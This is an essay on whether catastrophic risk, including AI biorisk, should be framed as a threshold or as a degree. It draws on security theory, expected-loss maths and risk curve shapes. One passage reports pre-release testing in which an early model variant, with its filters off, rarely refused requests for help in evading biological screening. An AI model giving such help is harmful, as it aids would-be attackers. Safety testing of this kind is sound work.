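# Thresholds or Degrees: How to Frame Catastrophic Risk in Security Decisions

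## What it means to treat a risk as a threshold or as a degree

Decision-makers have two ways to frame a danger that could kill very many people. Threshold framing treats a risk as acceptable on one side of a line and unacceptable on the other. Graded framing treats it as a quantity, so every increase or decrease matters and decision-makers can weigh each one against benefits. Engineers, lawmakers and public-health officials have long used both. AI companies now face the same choice whenever they decide whether to release a model.

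OpenAI released a model named GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. Models like it answer questions about viruses and laboratory methods, which makes them useful both to people who develop drugs and to people who want to start an epidemic. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, says that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make the antidote or vaccine. A company that removes the dangerous knowledge from its model therefore loses some of the medical benefit too.

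SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the work of a non-profit that tests models for biological misuse, records mixed changes in biological ability against earlier models and no distinct step up. It also records a fault. The model has two layers of protection: its own trained tendency to refuse, and separate filters around it. With the filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a new variant, which refused every one. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout. (Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a system, such as filters, access limits and protection against theft.)

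Suppose the managers decide by a threshold. They set a limit in advance, for instance that the model with its safeguards must not give a novice substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. If tests show that the model is within the limit, they release it. How far within the limit it falls doesn't affect their decision, and neither do the vaccines it might help develop. The fault that SecureBio found need not change their decision, because the version meant for customers refused the requests both before and after the repair.

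Managers who decide by degree would estimate how much the release raises the chance of an attack and the number of deaths an attack would cause, then weigh that against the medical gains. They would value the repair because the model now refuses an attacker who gets past the filters. They would make a further small reduction in risk if it took few resources. The two approaches differ most in that these managers would also accept a slightly higher risk for a large enough gain.

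Under either framing, managers end with a yes or a no, so graded framing also has a cut-off, which is to release a model if its benefits outweigh the expected harm. Because this cut-off depends on the benefits, a model that could lead to new antibiotics may pass at a level of risk at which a slightly better chatbot would fail. Under threshold framing, the cut-off is the same for both. Managers also have an option between yes and no, because a company can release a model to only some people. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all vet users for access to advanced capabilities, The Irish Times reports.

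The framing affects which evidence is useful. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that the same three developers tightened their precautions in 2025 when they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. That finding concerned a threshold, whereas a trial that the non-profit Active Site published in February 2026 measured the degree to which AI models help. Its 153 participants, who had minimal experience of biology, attempted laboratory tasks relevant to producing a virus, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Four people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five in the control group, and the trial found no significant benefit from the models.

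Both findings can be true. With so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect, and newer models may help more. Such a result is much more useful to a company that wants a best estimate than to one that has to rule out serious help.

### Risk, loss and the two kinds of threshold

In safety engineering, *risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity. For example, the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic this year combines how likely one is with how bad it would be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety standard, and contrasts it with the broader definition in ISO 31000, which counts any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including opportunities. The narrower definition suits a dispute in which benefits are weighed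 separately against risks.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, uses *severity* to cover both the number of people affected and the degree of harm. An outbreak that kills a thousand people is more severe than one that gives a thousand people a fever. *Catastrophe* has no agreed boundary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes its field's safety policies as concerned with risks that are "severe and irreversible", which is close to how the word is commonly used. A pandemic that killed millions would be both severe and irreversible, while a week-long power cut would at most be severe.

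*Expected loss* is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Where there are several possible outcomes, each with a probability $p_i$ and a loss $s_i$, one adds the products:

$$E = \sum_i p_i s_i$$

A one-in-ten-thousand annual chance of a million deaths and a one-in-a-hundred annual chance of ten thousand deaths both have an expected loss of 100 deaths a year. Whether a decision-maker should treat them as equally bad is debatable.

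The expected-loss formula can't distinguish degrees of risk when the possible loss is infinite. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises this problem for safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If a release carried even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity would appear infinite. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is infinite, so a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-billion chance have the same expected loss. Analysts who want to keep using expected loss have to put a finite figure on human extinction, even if it looks arbitrary.

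*Absolute risk* is the total risk after a decision, whoever causes it, and *marginal risk* is the part the decision adds compared with a stated baseline. If the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack is 1.0 per cent and releasing a new model would raise it to 1.1 per cent, the absolute risk after release is 1.1 per cent and the marginal risk is 0.1 of a percentage point. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider marginal risk easier to measure, because catastrophes are too rare to provide good figures for absolute risk.

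Marginal risk therefore depends heavily on the baseline, which may be human performance, the models of an earlier year, the company's own last model or a competitor's. If the chance of an attack had been 0.4 per cent with only the technology of 2023, the release in the example would carry a marginal risk of 0.7 of a percentage point rather than 0.1. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent in specifying which baseline they use. Williams and colleagues also warn that small increments accumulate. Even if no single release looks alarming, ten releases that each add 0.1 of a point add a full point in total.

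Marginal risk can be judged against a threshold just as well as by degree. Under GAMAB, a principle in European transport regulation, a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art, which sets the threshold for marginal risk at zero.

A *risk threshold* is a line drawn at a certain probability of a harm of a given severity. For example, American aviation guidance cited by Ziosi and colleagues limits the probability of failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. A *capability threshold* is a line drawn at something an AI model can do, used as a stand-in for the risk. A company might draw one at the point where a model outscores expert virologists on questions about failed experiments. Current models are well past that point. On a test that SecureBio developed, experts averaged 22 per cent and the latest models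 scored between 55 and 61 per cent, according to the Hindustan Times.

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues object that these often leave out factors outside the model, such as who wants to carry out an attack. They are right, but a risk threshold would need probabilities that nobody can estimate with confidence. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that specialists still disagree about how worried to be, partly because no AI-enabled attack on the feared scale has happened.

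Some developers narrow the gap by adding a second threshold. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) pairs an "enabling" capability threshold, which marks abilities that could lead to extreme harm without additional safeguards, with a threshold for whether the model is fit for release once the safeguards are in place. These correspond to what engineers call inherent risk, before safeguards, and residual risk, after them.

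### Four places where a line can lie

Two people who disagree about thresholds may be talking about different kinds of threshold. A threshold can be part of the concept of security, the danger itself, the decision rule, or what officials and companies tell the public.

A threshold can be part of the concept of security or part of the danger itself. Some people hold that a country is either secure or not, which puts a threshold in the concept, while others think countries are only more or less secure. This disagreement goes back to Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher. Whether a danger has a threshold depends on physics, biology or behaviour. In some cases the harm jumps when a quantity passes a critical value, as when a river tops its embankment, and in others it grows gradually.

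People draw the lines in decision rules. The legal scholar Adam Kolber calls a relationship "smooth" when a gradual change in the input produces a gradual change in the output, as with a dimmer, and "bumpy" when the same change sometimes has no effect and sometimes a dramatic one, as with an ordinary light switch. Kolber (2016), in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, compares a flat $100 fine for speeding with a fine of $10 for every mile per hour above the limit. Driving fast is equally dangerous under both rules.

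A threshold need not be precise. Kolber distinguishes a ban on driving above sixty miles per hour from a ban on driving "at an unsafe speed", but both divide legal driving from illegal. A company that promises to withhold any model that gives novices "substantial" help has also adopted threshold framing, even if nobody can say where "substantial" begins.

Radiation regulators set fixed limits on a danger that specialists treat as a matter of degree. Specialists calculate the risk of low doses as proportional to the risk observed at high ones, which the Health Physics Society, a professional body for radiation safety, describes as a deliberately conservative assumption. Under that assumption, every dose carries some risk. International limits allow workers 20 millisieverts a year and members of the public 1, although the Society notes that the same physiology governs both groups. Scientists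 still dispute whether such low doses do any harm, so there may be a biological threshold, but it could not explain why the limit for workers is twenty times the limit for the public.

A harm that has a threshold can also be managed by degree. An embankment holds until the water tops it, and then most of the damage comes at once. But the river authority does not know how high next year's flood will be, so each extra ten centimetres of embankment makes a breach a little less likely and gradually lowers the expected loss. The authority can keep building as long as each addition is expected to prevent more damage than it costs.

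Kolber's later essay *Line Drawing in the Dark* (2021) argues for smooth rules on the ground that a slightly misplaced line makes their results only slightly wrong, whereas a bumpy rule gets every case between the line's actual and correct positions badly wrong. This argument depends on the danger being smooth as well as the rule. An authority that builds its wall only a centimetre too low may still lose the town.

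A public statement can present a risk as a threshold even when the reasoning behind it treats the risk as a degree. For example, a company may have a detailed estimate of the risk but announce only that a model is safe to release. When a developer says it "can no longer rule out" serious help to novices, the probability could be 1 per cent or 50 per cent. Public statements can also go out of date. Model cards, the documents that developers publish with a model, describe only how safeguards performed at launch, according to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). SecureBio's repeated tests in October and November 2026 found most models steady, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless biology questions rose from about 37 to 57 per cent.

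GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers' biological evaluations differ in methods, baselines and reporting formats, so when developers publish degrees of risk instead of verdicts, readers can hardly compare one company's figure with another's.

### Levels as several thresholds

Many organisations use ordered levels, such as low, medium and high, instead of a single threshold or a number. Setting three levels means setting two thresholds. SecureBio sorts the 542 prompts in its BioTIER test this way. It would restrict the most dangerous topics, let verified researchers access potentially risky ones, and leave the rest of biology open to everyone.

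Levels keep the jumps of a threshold. American federal law sets no mandatory minimum sentence for trafficking less than 500 grams of cocaine, five years from 500 grams and ten from five kilograms, in the example of a forum post, *brackets are a bad way to regulate*. One gram separates no minimum from five years, while the difference between 600 grams and 4,900 leaves the minimum unchanged. The post concludes that a trafficker who already holds 500 grams has no marginal incentive to stop there. (The judge can still vary the sentence above the minimum, which softens the effect.)

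Adding levels makes the jumps between them smaller. If a rule divides a range of width $R$ into $n$ equal levels and treats every case as though it lay in the middle of its level, the largest possible error is $R/(2n)$, which is a quarter of the range with two levels and a twentieth with ten. Many fine levels therefore approach a graded scale in this respect. However, the names of levels give only an order, and graded framing also needs amounts. "High" is above "medium", but nobody can say how many medium risks equal a high one, or subtract either from a benefit, until someone assigns numbers to them.

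The boundaries between levels may also be based on something other than the danger itself. Apollo Research describes loss of control over AI systems as a spectrum and divides it into three bands, which it calls qualitatively distinct. But the upper limit of the lowest band, "deviation", is the level of economic damage at which American agencies begin to count an event as national. That figure comes from an administrative rule, and there is no reason to expect AI systems to behave differently above it than below it.

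The dispute over framing involves two questions. The conceptual question is whether security is a condition that holds or fails, or something that people have more or less of. The practical question is which framing leads to better decisions about catastrophic risks, and under what conditions. Answering the first does not settle the second. A person may think that security comes in degrees and still want a company to commit to a fixed threshold, for fear that managers eager to release a model would understate the risk.

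## Is security a condition or a quantity?

Writers on the concept of security have mostly had states and armies in mind. Whether security is a condition or a quantity affects how much a government should spend on it. If a country is either secure or insecure, its government should spend until it is secure and then stop, but if security comes in degrees, the government has to decide how much is enough.

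### Security as a condition

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes imagines people living without any power strong enough to keep them all in awe. Even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or with allies, so each has a reason to attack first. Hobbes calls this war, whether or not anyone is fighting. He compares it to bad weather, which is an inclination to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. War is likewise a period in which everyone knows that others are willing to fight, and Hobbes calls all other time peace.

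That leaves nothing between war and peace. The two also differ in what people can do. In war nobody farms, sails or builds, because nobody can count on keeping the results.

Some of Hobbes's observations fit a graded view better. He notes that people who live under laws and armed officers still carry weapons on journeys, lock their doors at night and lock their chests against their servants. Peace leaves some danger, and people take further steps to reduce it. In a later chapter, Hobbes asks how many people must join together to be secure. He gives no fixed number, because the answer depends on the enemy. A group is large enough when the enemy's advantage is no longer obvious enough to tempt him to attack. The enemy either attacks or doesn't, but his choice depends on relative strength, which varies by degree.

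*The concept of security* (Baldwin, 1997) quotes two modern statements of the binary view. The American general Jacob Devers held that a half-secure country is not secure at all. Barry Buzan, a scholar of international relations, wrote in *People, States and Fear* that the word "security" implies an absolute condition rather than a spectrum like that between hot and cold. He also thought that if security were a matter of degree, people would have to ask how much is enough, and that this question had no objective answer.

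Baldwin replies that people commonly speak of being more or less secure. As for the supposedly unanswerable question, economists have long studied how to divide scarce resources between competing aims. No state can be absolutely secure, so every state settles for some degree of security, whether or not its leaders admit it.

Baldwin is right about usage, but Buzan may also have a point. Some words name an end point that things can approach. A glass is either full or not, yet one glass can be fuller than another. If "secure" works like "full", it implies an absolute condition but also allows degrees. In the strict sense, every country would be insecure, just as hardly any glass is full to the last drop. That sense would be useless for choosing between two defence budgets, because both would leave the country insecure.

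### Security as a matter of degree

In *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, Wolfers (1952) describes security as something a nation can have more or less of, like wealth or power. He defines it objectively as the absence of threats to what the nation has already acquired, such as its independence and territory, and subjectively as the absence of fear of an attack on them. In either sense, a nation's security can range from almost none to almost complete.

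A state's fear of attack can differ from the actual danger. After the First World War, France asked for additional guarantees against Germany. Other members of the League of Nations suspected that French fears were exaggerated and wanted an objective assessment. Wolfers doubts that anyone could have given them one, since estimating the chance of a future attack always involves some speculation. He accepts that security has degrees but denies that anyone can measure them objectively.

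He gives two reasons why a nation should not simply seek as much security as it can get. First, each increase in security means giving up something else people value, and at some point the gain is no longer worth the sacrifice. Second, when a nation arms itself, other countries can't easily tell whether its weapons are meant for defence or attack, so they arm in response and cancel the gain. Because of this problem, which scholars call the security dilemma, a government that keeps adding arms may end up less secure than one that stopped earlier.

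Baldwin adjusts Wolfers's definition to "a low probability of damage to acquired values" so that it covers dangers such as earthquakes. A building code can't make an earthquake less likely, but it adds to security by making damage less likely. The new wording still contains a vague threshold, since it doesn't specify how low the probability must be. Baldwin deals with this by requiring anyone who compares policies to state the degree of security sought. They should also state whose security it is, for which values, against which threats, by what means, at what cost and over what period.

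Security may be several quantities rather than one. Wolfers gives an example from the peace talks of 1919. Britain was ready to offer France guarantees for the short run, while the French expected the danger from Germany to become acute only after about ten years. A treaty could have made France safer for five years and no safer after that. Threats also differ, and Welch argues in *Security* that one can estimate security only for a particular object facing a particular source of harm. A country may become safer from invasion and more exposed to epidemics in the same year. Nobody can say whether it has become more secure overall without deciding how much each danger matters.

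Welch also holds that security is always a matter of degree, and he explains well why people still use thresholds. The technical experts who write international standards for protecting data know of better protections than the standards require, but most organisations could not afford them. The required level therefore reflects cost as well as safety. Once the experts have made this trade-off, an organisation that follows the standard treats security as a condition it either meets or fails.

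### How much security is worth

Baldwin describes three ways to value security against other aims and thinks only one of them helps a government set a budget.

Under the *prime-value* approach, security comes before everything else. Its supporters ask, as Hobbes did, what life would be like without security, and conclude that people must have it before they can enjoy prosperity or freedom. Baldwin replies that life without breathable air, drinkable water, salt, food or shelter would be just as bad, so the same reasoning would put each of them first. The approach also sets no limit on spending, because a government can always buy a little more security but never absolute security. People don't behave as if security came first, either. Prehistoric people left the safety of their caves for food, water or adventure, and even countries at war spend some of their resources on feeding and housing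 their populations.

The *core-value* approach treats security as one of several values that outrank the rest. This is less extreme, but its supporters have to explain why some values are core and others are not. They also face a version of the earlier problem, because if core values always come first, a government can't justify spending anything on other values while more money could still improve a core one.

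Baldwin prefers the *marginal-value* approach, under which the value of a little more security depends on how much a country already has. A glass of water is worth a lot to someone stranded in a desert and nothing to someone drowning in a lake. On this view, a government should spend more on security only as long as an extra dollar brings more benefit there than it would elsewhere.

Suppose the first billion spent on defence would prevent losses worth 5 billion, the second 3 billion, the third 1.5 billion and the fourth 0.8 billion, while each billion spent on hospitals would bring benefits worth 2 billion. The government should spend two billion on defence and the rest on hospitals. Under the prime-value approach, it would also spend the third and fourth billions on defence, and keep spending as long as each further billion brought any improvement at all.

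Baldwin shows convincingly that the other two approaches can't produce a budget. His own approach needs the kind of estimates that Wolfers thought nobody could make objectively. It also depends on diminishing returns. Half a flood barrier may protect nobody, in which case all the benefit comes from the last billion spent. A government that judged each billion separately would then never start the barrier. It can still weigh costs against benefits, but it has to compare the whole project with the alternatives.

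### Whose security

A national budget does not show which people become safer. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron takes up this question in *Safety and security*, a revised version of a 2006 article, but first asks what a person's security consists of. He starts with what he calls the pure safety conception, in which people are secure to the extent that nobody is likely to kill or injure them.

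Waldron argues that security includes safety but requires more. People who stay alive by cowering in sealed rooms, or who survive a long period of terror by luck, are safe in this sense, but nobody would call them secure. To be secure, people also need some assurance in advance that they will be safe, because they want to make plans that depend on being alive and unharmed later. Waldron takes this idea from the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued that property is worth little to owners who can't expect to keep it.

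Waldron therefore suggests that security is largely a way of enjoying other goods. A person can enjoy health, property or religious freedom securely or insecurely. This complicates the familiar trade-off between liberty and security, since people also want their liberties to be secure. Waldron still sees a trade-off. A government may have to choose between making people surer of their safety and making them surer of their freedom from arbitrary arrest.

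If security is a way in which particular people enjoy particular goods, it matters who has it. In a town of 1,000 people who each face a 1 per cent chance of being killed this year, the expected number of deaths is ten. A policy that cut the risk to 0.1 per cent for 900 of them and raised it to 5 per cent for the other 100 would lower the expected number to 5.9. By that measure the town would be more secure, but those 100 people would be in five times as much danger as before.

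Waldron asks whether a government should maximise security in this way, guarantee everyone a minimum as a basic right, or distribute security by principles of justice. Hobbes thought a ruler had done his duty if he made every effort to provide for the welfare of as many subjects as possible for as long as possible, but Waldron finds no adequate argument for this view in Hobbes. A guaranteed minimum sets a threshold for each person. If the town's council refused to expose anyone to a risk above 2 per cent, it would reject the policy and accept about four more deaths. A limit on the total number of deaths would not protect the hundred.

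Waldron argues that the other 900 also have a selfish reason to object, because security extends into the future. A government that endangers some people today for the sake of others may endanger different people tomorrow, and the 900 can't be sure they won't be among them. He admits that this argument is weaker when the government always picks on the same minority. White Americans, for instance, had little reason to fear measures aimed at people who looked Arab. He argues that they would still lose something, because they would feel secure as white Americans rather than simply as Americans. That loss is real but much smaller than what the minority suffers, so the minority's own claim is a better basis for a minimum.

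Economists sometimes avoid the question of distribution by calling national defence a public good, meaning that nobody can exclude a resident from its benefits. Waldron calls this "a bit of a cheat". Everyone benefits from living in a country that its enemies leave alone, but that doesn't mean the government protects everyone in it equally well.

### Probability or being sure

Herington (2015), in *Philosophy*, observes that contemporary philosophers have rarely examined the concept of security at length. He has since proposed definitions based on probability, which *Just to be sure?* (Daemen 2024) describes and criticises. Herington defines a person's *fact-relative* security of some good as the objective probability that she will enjoy it, and her *belief-relative* security as the probability she assigns to enjoying it. He adds the *affect* of security, a feeling of calm assurance.

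Daemen objects that a probability is only a parameter, like height or temperature. Everyone has a height, including people who aren't tall. If security were simply a probability, then someone with a one-in-a-hundred chance of keeping her home would still have security, just 1 per cent of it. Daemen thinks the word should refer to something a person can lack. She defines security as being sure of a good in three respects: the person will in fact enjoy it, she believes that she will, and she has no fear that she won't. The belief and the lack of fear must also rest on an appropriate awareness of the facts.

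This sounds like the binary view, but Daemen says security is not all or nothing. She compares it with concepts such as freedom. One can define freedom without numbers, as the absence of interference, and still ask how free somebody is.

Daemen's example is a renter who wants to stay in her home. If the landlord plans to keep renting it to her, and she knows this, expects to stay and has no fear, both Daemen and Herington would call her secure. Now suppose the landlord is planning to evict her, and she is calm because she hasn't heard. By Herington's definitions, her fact-relative security is low, her belief-relative security is high, and she feels secure. By Daemen's definition, she does not have security of her home, because her confidence has nothing to do with what the landlord intends.

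In a third case, the landlord hasn't decided, the chances are even, and the renter knows it. Herington would put her security at one half, both in fact and in belief. On Daemen's account she is not sure of her home, though it would be natural to say she is closer to being sure than a renter who has received an eviction notice. Both accounts can rank these renters in the same order, but they differ over whether security is defined by an end point on the scale, as "full" is.

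They also differ over reassurance. If the landlord who plans an eviction sends the renter a reassuring letter, she becomes more secure on two of Herington's three measures, but not by Daemen's definition. That counts in Daemen's favour, since an official who calms the public by hiding a danger has not made anyone more secure.

If the definition includes fear, however, a renter with an unbreakable lease and an irrational dread of eviction would lack full security, and so would a nation that panicked over a trivial threat. Welch leaves feelings out because a government that counted them could end up spending money to relieve irrational fears. Waldron includes them and admits that this raises hard questions, since some fears might subside only if the government locked up innocent people, but he replies that people shouldn't define a concept so as to avoid such questions. Most passengers on the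 Titanic felt secure, but their confidence did not reduce the danger from icebergs, so Welch's definition is the safer starting point for deciding how much to spend on a catastrophic risk.

### A threshold in politics

Even if security comes in degrees, politicians may treat it as a special category. Buzan later worked with Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde on a theory of *securitisation*, the process by which an issue becomes a matter of security. In their account, a speaker, usually a political leader, presents something as a threat to survival. If the audience accepts this, the leader can take emergency measures that the ordinary rules would not allow, and the issue is no longer subject to the normal bargaining over budgets, votes and competing interests.

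Declaring an emergency creates a political threshold, whatever the level of danger. The danger from a virus can grow steadily for weeks before a government makes that declaration, which changes its powers all at once.

The word "security" influences debate even when nobody declares an emergency. Wolfers recalls the American debate over the St Lawrence Seaway, a shipping route whose purpose was mainly economic. Its supporters stressed its value for wartime defence, and some opponents replied that an enemy could easily attack it. Both sides evidently expected security arguments to count for more than economic ones.

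Baldwin thinks that scholars should not make urgency part of the definition of security. Navies that want frigates and educators who want scholarships both have a reason to call their causes matters of national security. If security issues are urgent by definition, no security threat can be minor, and anyone who uses the label has already claimed that the issue outranks others. A budget office could no longer ask whether the next frigate is worth its price. This criticism doesn't refute the theory of securitisation as a description of politics, since politicians may well use the word to end arguments about costs even if analysts should not.

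Welch goes further and denies that security depends on such declarations. A cracked dam threatens the town below it before any official has said so, and officials can announce a threat that doesn't exist. He also argues that a threat to security doesn't have to endanger anyone's survival. He is persuasive about the concept, but securitisation still helps explain why the binary view appeals to people in power, who don't have to say how much security is enough once others accept that survival is at stake.

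Moving an issue out of ordinary politics can help when a danger leaves no time for bargaining. But Waldron points out that people also want ordinary procedures to be secure. They value knowing that the police need a warrant to search and that anyone arrested will get an early hearing. A government that suspends such rules to fight terrorism may lower the risk of an attack and still make people less sure that their way of life will continue.

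### Order as a precondition

Hobbes's argument suggests a compromise between the binary and graded views. Perhaps people need a minimum of public order before they can enjoy anything else. Order would then have a threshold, while security above the minimum would be one good among many and come in degrees. Baldwin partly agrees, saying that people need a minimum of security to stay alive, just as they need a minimum of water. In *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, Waldron (2009) draws on the philosopher Henry Shue to consider the same idea for rights. If rights are worth nothing to people who live in constant danger, security may be a precondition for enjoying any rights.

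The idea is plausible for a society in which anyone may kill anyone, but it is less clear that there is a single level of security above which other goods become possible. Suppose a farmer spends 40 on growing grain worth 100. Sowing is profitable on average if the chance of keeping the harvest is above 40 per cent. An orchard that costs 100 and yields fruit worth 250 after ten years also needs a 40 per cent chance of success (leaving interest aside), but raiders must spare it ten years running, which requires a chance of about 91 per cent each year. As order weakens, farmers will give up orchards long before they give up grain. The activities that Hobbes thought impossible in war would also fail at different levels of disorder, the long-term ones first. Order may also collapse suddenly, for instance if each family that flees leaves the rest harder to defend, but that depends on how a society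 works rather than on what "security" means.

Hobbes himself also limits the claim. He says that kings live in a permanent posture of war towards one another, with forts, garrisons and spies, yet their subjects go on working. People apparently need order at home much more than they need their country to be secure against every rival.

Suppose, however, that some minimum of order really is necessary for everything else. Waldron denies that it would then deserve absolute priority. Astronaut training is a necessary condition for his visiting the moon, but he has no reason to begin it, because he is never going to go. A necessary condition is worth supplying only if the other conditions can be met too. And if people value security for the sake of their rights, it would be perverse to spend everything on security and nothing on the rights. (Waldron adds that people also value survival for its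 own sake, so this argument doesn't cover the whole of security.)

The theorist Kenneth Waltz wrote that states can pursue other goals only if their survival is assured. Baldwin answers that no state can make its survival certain, so Waltz has to say how much assurance is enough. Similarly, a government can't guarantee that public order will last. It can only make a collapse less likely, perhaps reducing the chance from one in a hundred a year to one in a thousand. If order had absolute priority, the government would have to reduce the chance to one in a million, and then further, before it spent anything on schools. At some point it has to choose a probability of collapse that it will accept, and it can't determine that probability just from knowing that order is a precondition for other goals.

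The compromise therefore can't replace the graded view, but it does bear on how large the loss is. When a catastrophe destroys public order, survivors also lose most of the other things they valued. A government has good reason to spend more on preventing such a catastrophe than on preventing one that kills as many people at first but leaves courts, farms and hospitals working.

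## Dangers that change suddenly

Even if security comes in degrees, it may barely change over a long stretch and then change a great deal over a short one. Baldwin's advice to spend until the next dollar brings more benefit elsewhere works well only if each dollar buys some safety, which depends on the danger.

### Four shapes

Suppose an operator can set exposure to a danger anywhere from 0 to 100. Exposure might be the dose of a chemical, the load on a bridge or the number of days between inspections. Each unit of safety lowers exposure by one.

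When risk follows a *straight line*, every unit of safety removes the same amount of risk. The conservative assumption about low doses of radiation is that they work this way. An operator who accepts this assumption can work out what a unit of safety is worth without knowing the current exposure.

On a *rising curve*, each unit of exposure adds more risk than the one before. This can happen when several things have to go wrong together. Suppose a plant has two independent safety valves, and the chance that each has stuck rises by one percentage point for each day since the last inspection. The chance that both have stuck is 1 per cent after ten days and 4 per cent after twenty. If an operator starts from a high exposure, the first reductions in exposure lower the risk most, and each later one lowers it less.

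On an *S-curve*, the risk stays near zero at low exposures, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty. Many poisons work like this, because people differ in how much they can tolerate. One common S-curve is the logistic function, here with its steepest point at 50:

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x-50)/5}}$$

On a *step*, nothing happens below a critical value and disaster is certain above it.

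The table shows how many percentage points of risk one unit of safety removes. In all four shapes, the risk of disaster goes from almost none at 0 to near certainty at 100.

| Cut in exposure | Straight line | Rising curve | S-curve | Step at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 79 | 1 | 1.59 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 50 to 49 | 1 | 0.99 | 5.0 | 100 |
| 20 to 19 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0 |

If risk follows the S-curve, an operator at 80 who judged each unit separately might never start making reductions, because the next unit removes only a twentieth of a point of risk. Going from 80 to 40 would remove 88 points, so the operator has to compare whole programmes, as with the half-built flood barrier. At 20, the operator has already removed nearly all the risk and can reasonably spend the money on something else.

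### A step at an unknown place

People rarely know exactly where a step lies. Suppose a bridge will collapse at some load between 40 and 60 tonnes, and every load in that range is equally likely to be the critical one. A planner who sets the limit at 45 tonnes accepts a 25 per cent chance of collapse, because a quarter of the range lies below 45. A limit of 46 tonnes would raise the chance to 30 per cent. Each extra tonne between 40 and 60 adds the same 5 percentage points, so the planner's risk rises steadily with the limit, even though the bridge would collapse suddenly at a single load.

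An operator who has already taken 45 tonnes across safely knows more than the planner did. The critical load must lie between 45 and 60 tonnes, so the chance that the next tonne brings the bridge down is 1 in 15, or 6.7 per cent. (This agrees with the planner's figure of 5 per cent for that tonne, which is the 75 per cent chance of getting past 45 multiplied by 1 in 15.) Each heavier load that crosses safely shows that the bridge can bear it, but also narrows the range where the critical load can lie. The chance that the next tonne brings the bridge down therefore rises to 1 in 10 at 50 tonnes and 1 in 5 at 55.

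Now suppose a collapse would cost 1,000 and the operator raises the load one tonne at a time. If each extra tonne is worth 40, the operator should stop at 40 tonnes, because the next tonne has an expected cost of 50. If each is worth 60, the operator should stop at 44 tonnes, and if each is worth 90, at 49. If everyone knew that the bridge would fail at exactly 50 tonnes, the operator would stop just short of 50 in all three cases. Because the failure point is uncertain, the best place to stop rises gradually with the value of each extra tonne, even though the collapse itself would be sudden.

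That conclusion fails if the range is narrow. If engineers know that the critical load lies between 49.9 and 50.1 tonnes, each hundredth of a tonne within the range adds 5 percentage points of risk and hardly any benefit. All three operators would stop at 49.9, and a fixed limit would serve them as well as a calculation.

It also fails if the danger gives reliable warning. Suppose a crack always appears two tonnes before the bridge would collapse. An operator who starts well below 40 tonnes, adds one tonne at a time and stops at the first crack will never bring the bridge down, however wide the range. If only four bridges in five crack first, an operator who reaches 45 tonnes without seeing a crack has about a 1 in 67 chance of collapsing the bridge with the next tonne, compared with 1 in 15 if bridges never gave warning. The operator still has to weigh that remaining risk against the benefit.

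These calculations all assume that an overloaded bridge collapses at once. If the bridge took years to fail, the operator who had reached 45 could not rule out that 42 had already been too much. The calculations also assume a single decision-maker, and experiments suggest that groups find it harder to avoid a tipping point when they are unsure where it lies.

### The logistic success curve

People who work on AI safety often call the S-curve a "logistic success curve". The phrase comes from *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote it, co-founded MIRI and has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone.

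In the dialogue, a company is building drones that will buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. Amber, an investor, fears that people will trick the drones into giving money away and that the company's head, Mr Topaz, doesn't take this seriously. She thinks raising the chance of a secure product from 0 to 10 per cent would be very valuable. Coral, a security expert, answers that effort multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. If the odds of failure start at 1,000,000 to 1, some tactful advice to Topaz might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1. The chance of success would still round to 0.0 per cent. Coral thinks looking for improvements could make a lot of sense for a project that already had a 15 per cent chance.

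The mathematics is simple. If $p$ is the chance of success, the odds are $p/(1-p)$, and the logarithm of the odds is

$$\text{logit}(p) = \log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a fivefold improvement in the odds is the same distance on this scale from any starting point. In percentage points, the gain depends on the starting point. At odds of a million to one against, the improvement adds 0.0004 of a percentage point to the chance of success. From 15 per cent, it raises the chance to about 47 per cent, a gain some 80,000 times as large.

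One can write any probability as log odds, so the curve by itself implies very little. Coral is pessimistic because she assumes that a given effort multiplies the odds by about the same factor whatever the starting odds, and that Topaz starts with almost no chance of success. She chose the million-to-one odds for the sake of argument, and she bases her low opinion of Topaz on Amber's description of him.

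Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that Coral has misjudged Topaz and that his project has a 15 per cent chance of success. A fivefold improvement in the odds would then raise the project's chance of success by about 3 percentage points on average, with nearly all of the gain coming from the case in which she is wrong. As with the bridge, someone who doesn't know where the steep part lies has a reason to care about small changes. Coral could still reply that the same effort would do more good elsewhere, such as in a rival project under a better leader.

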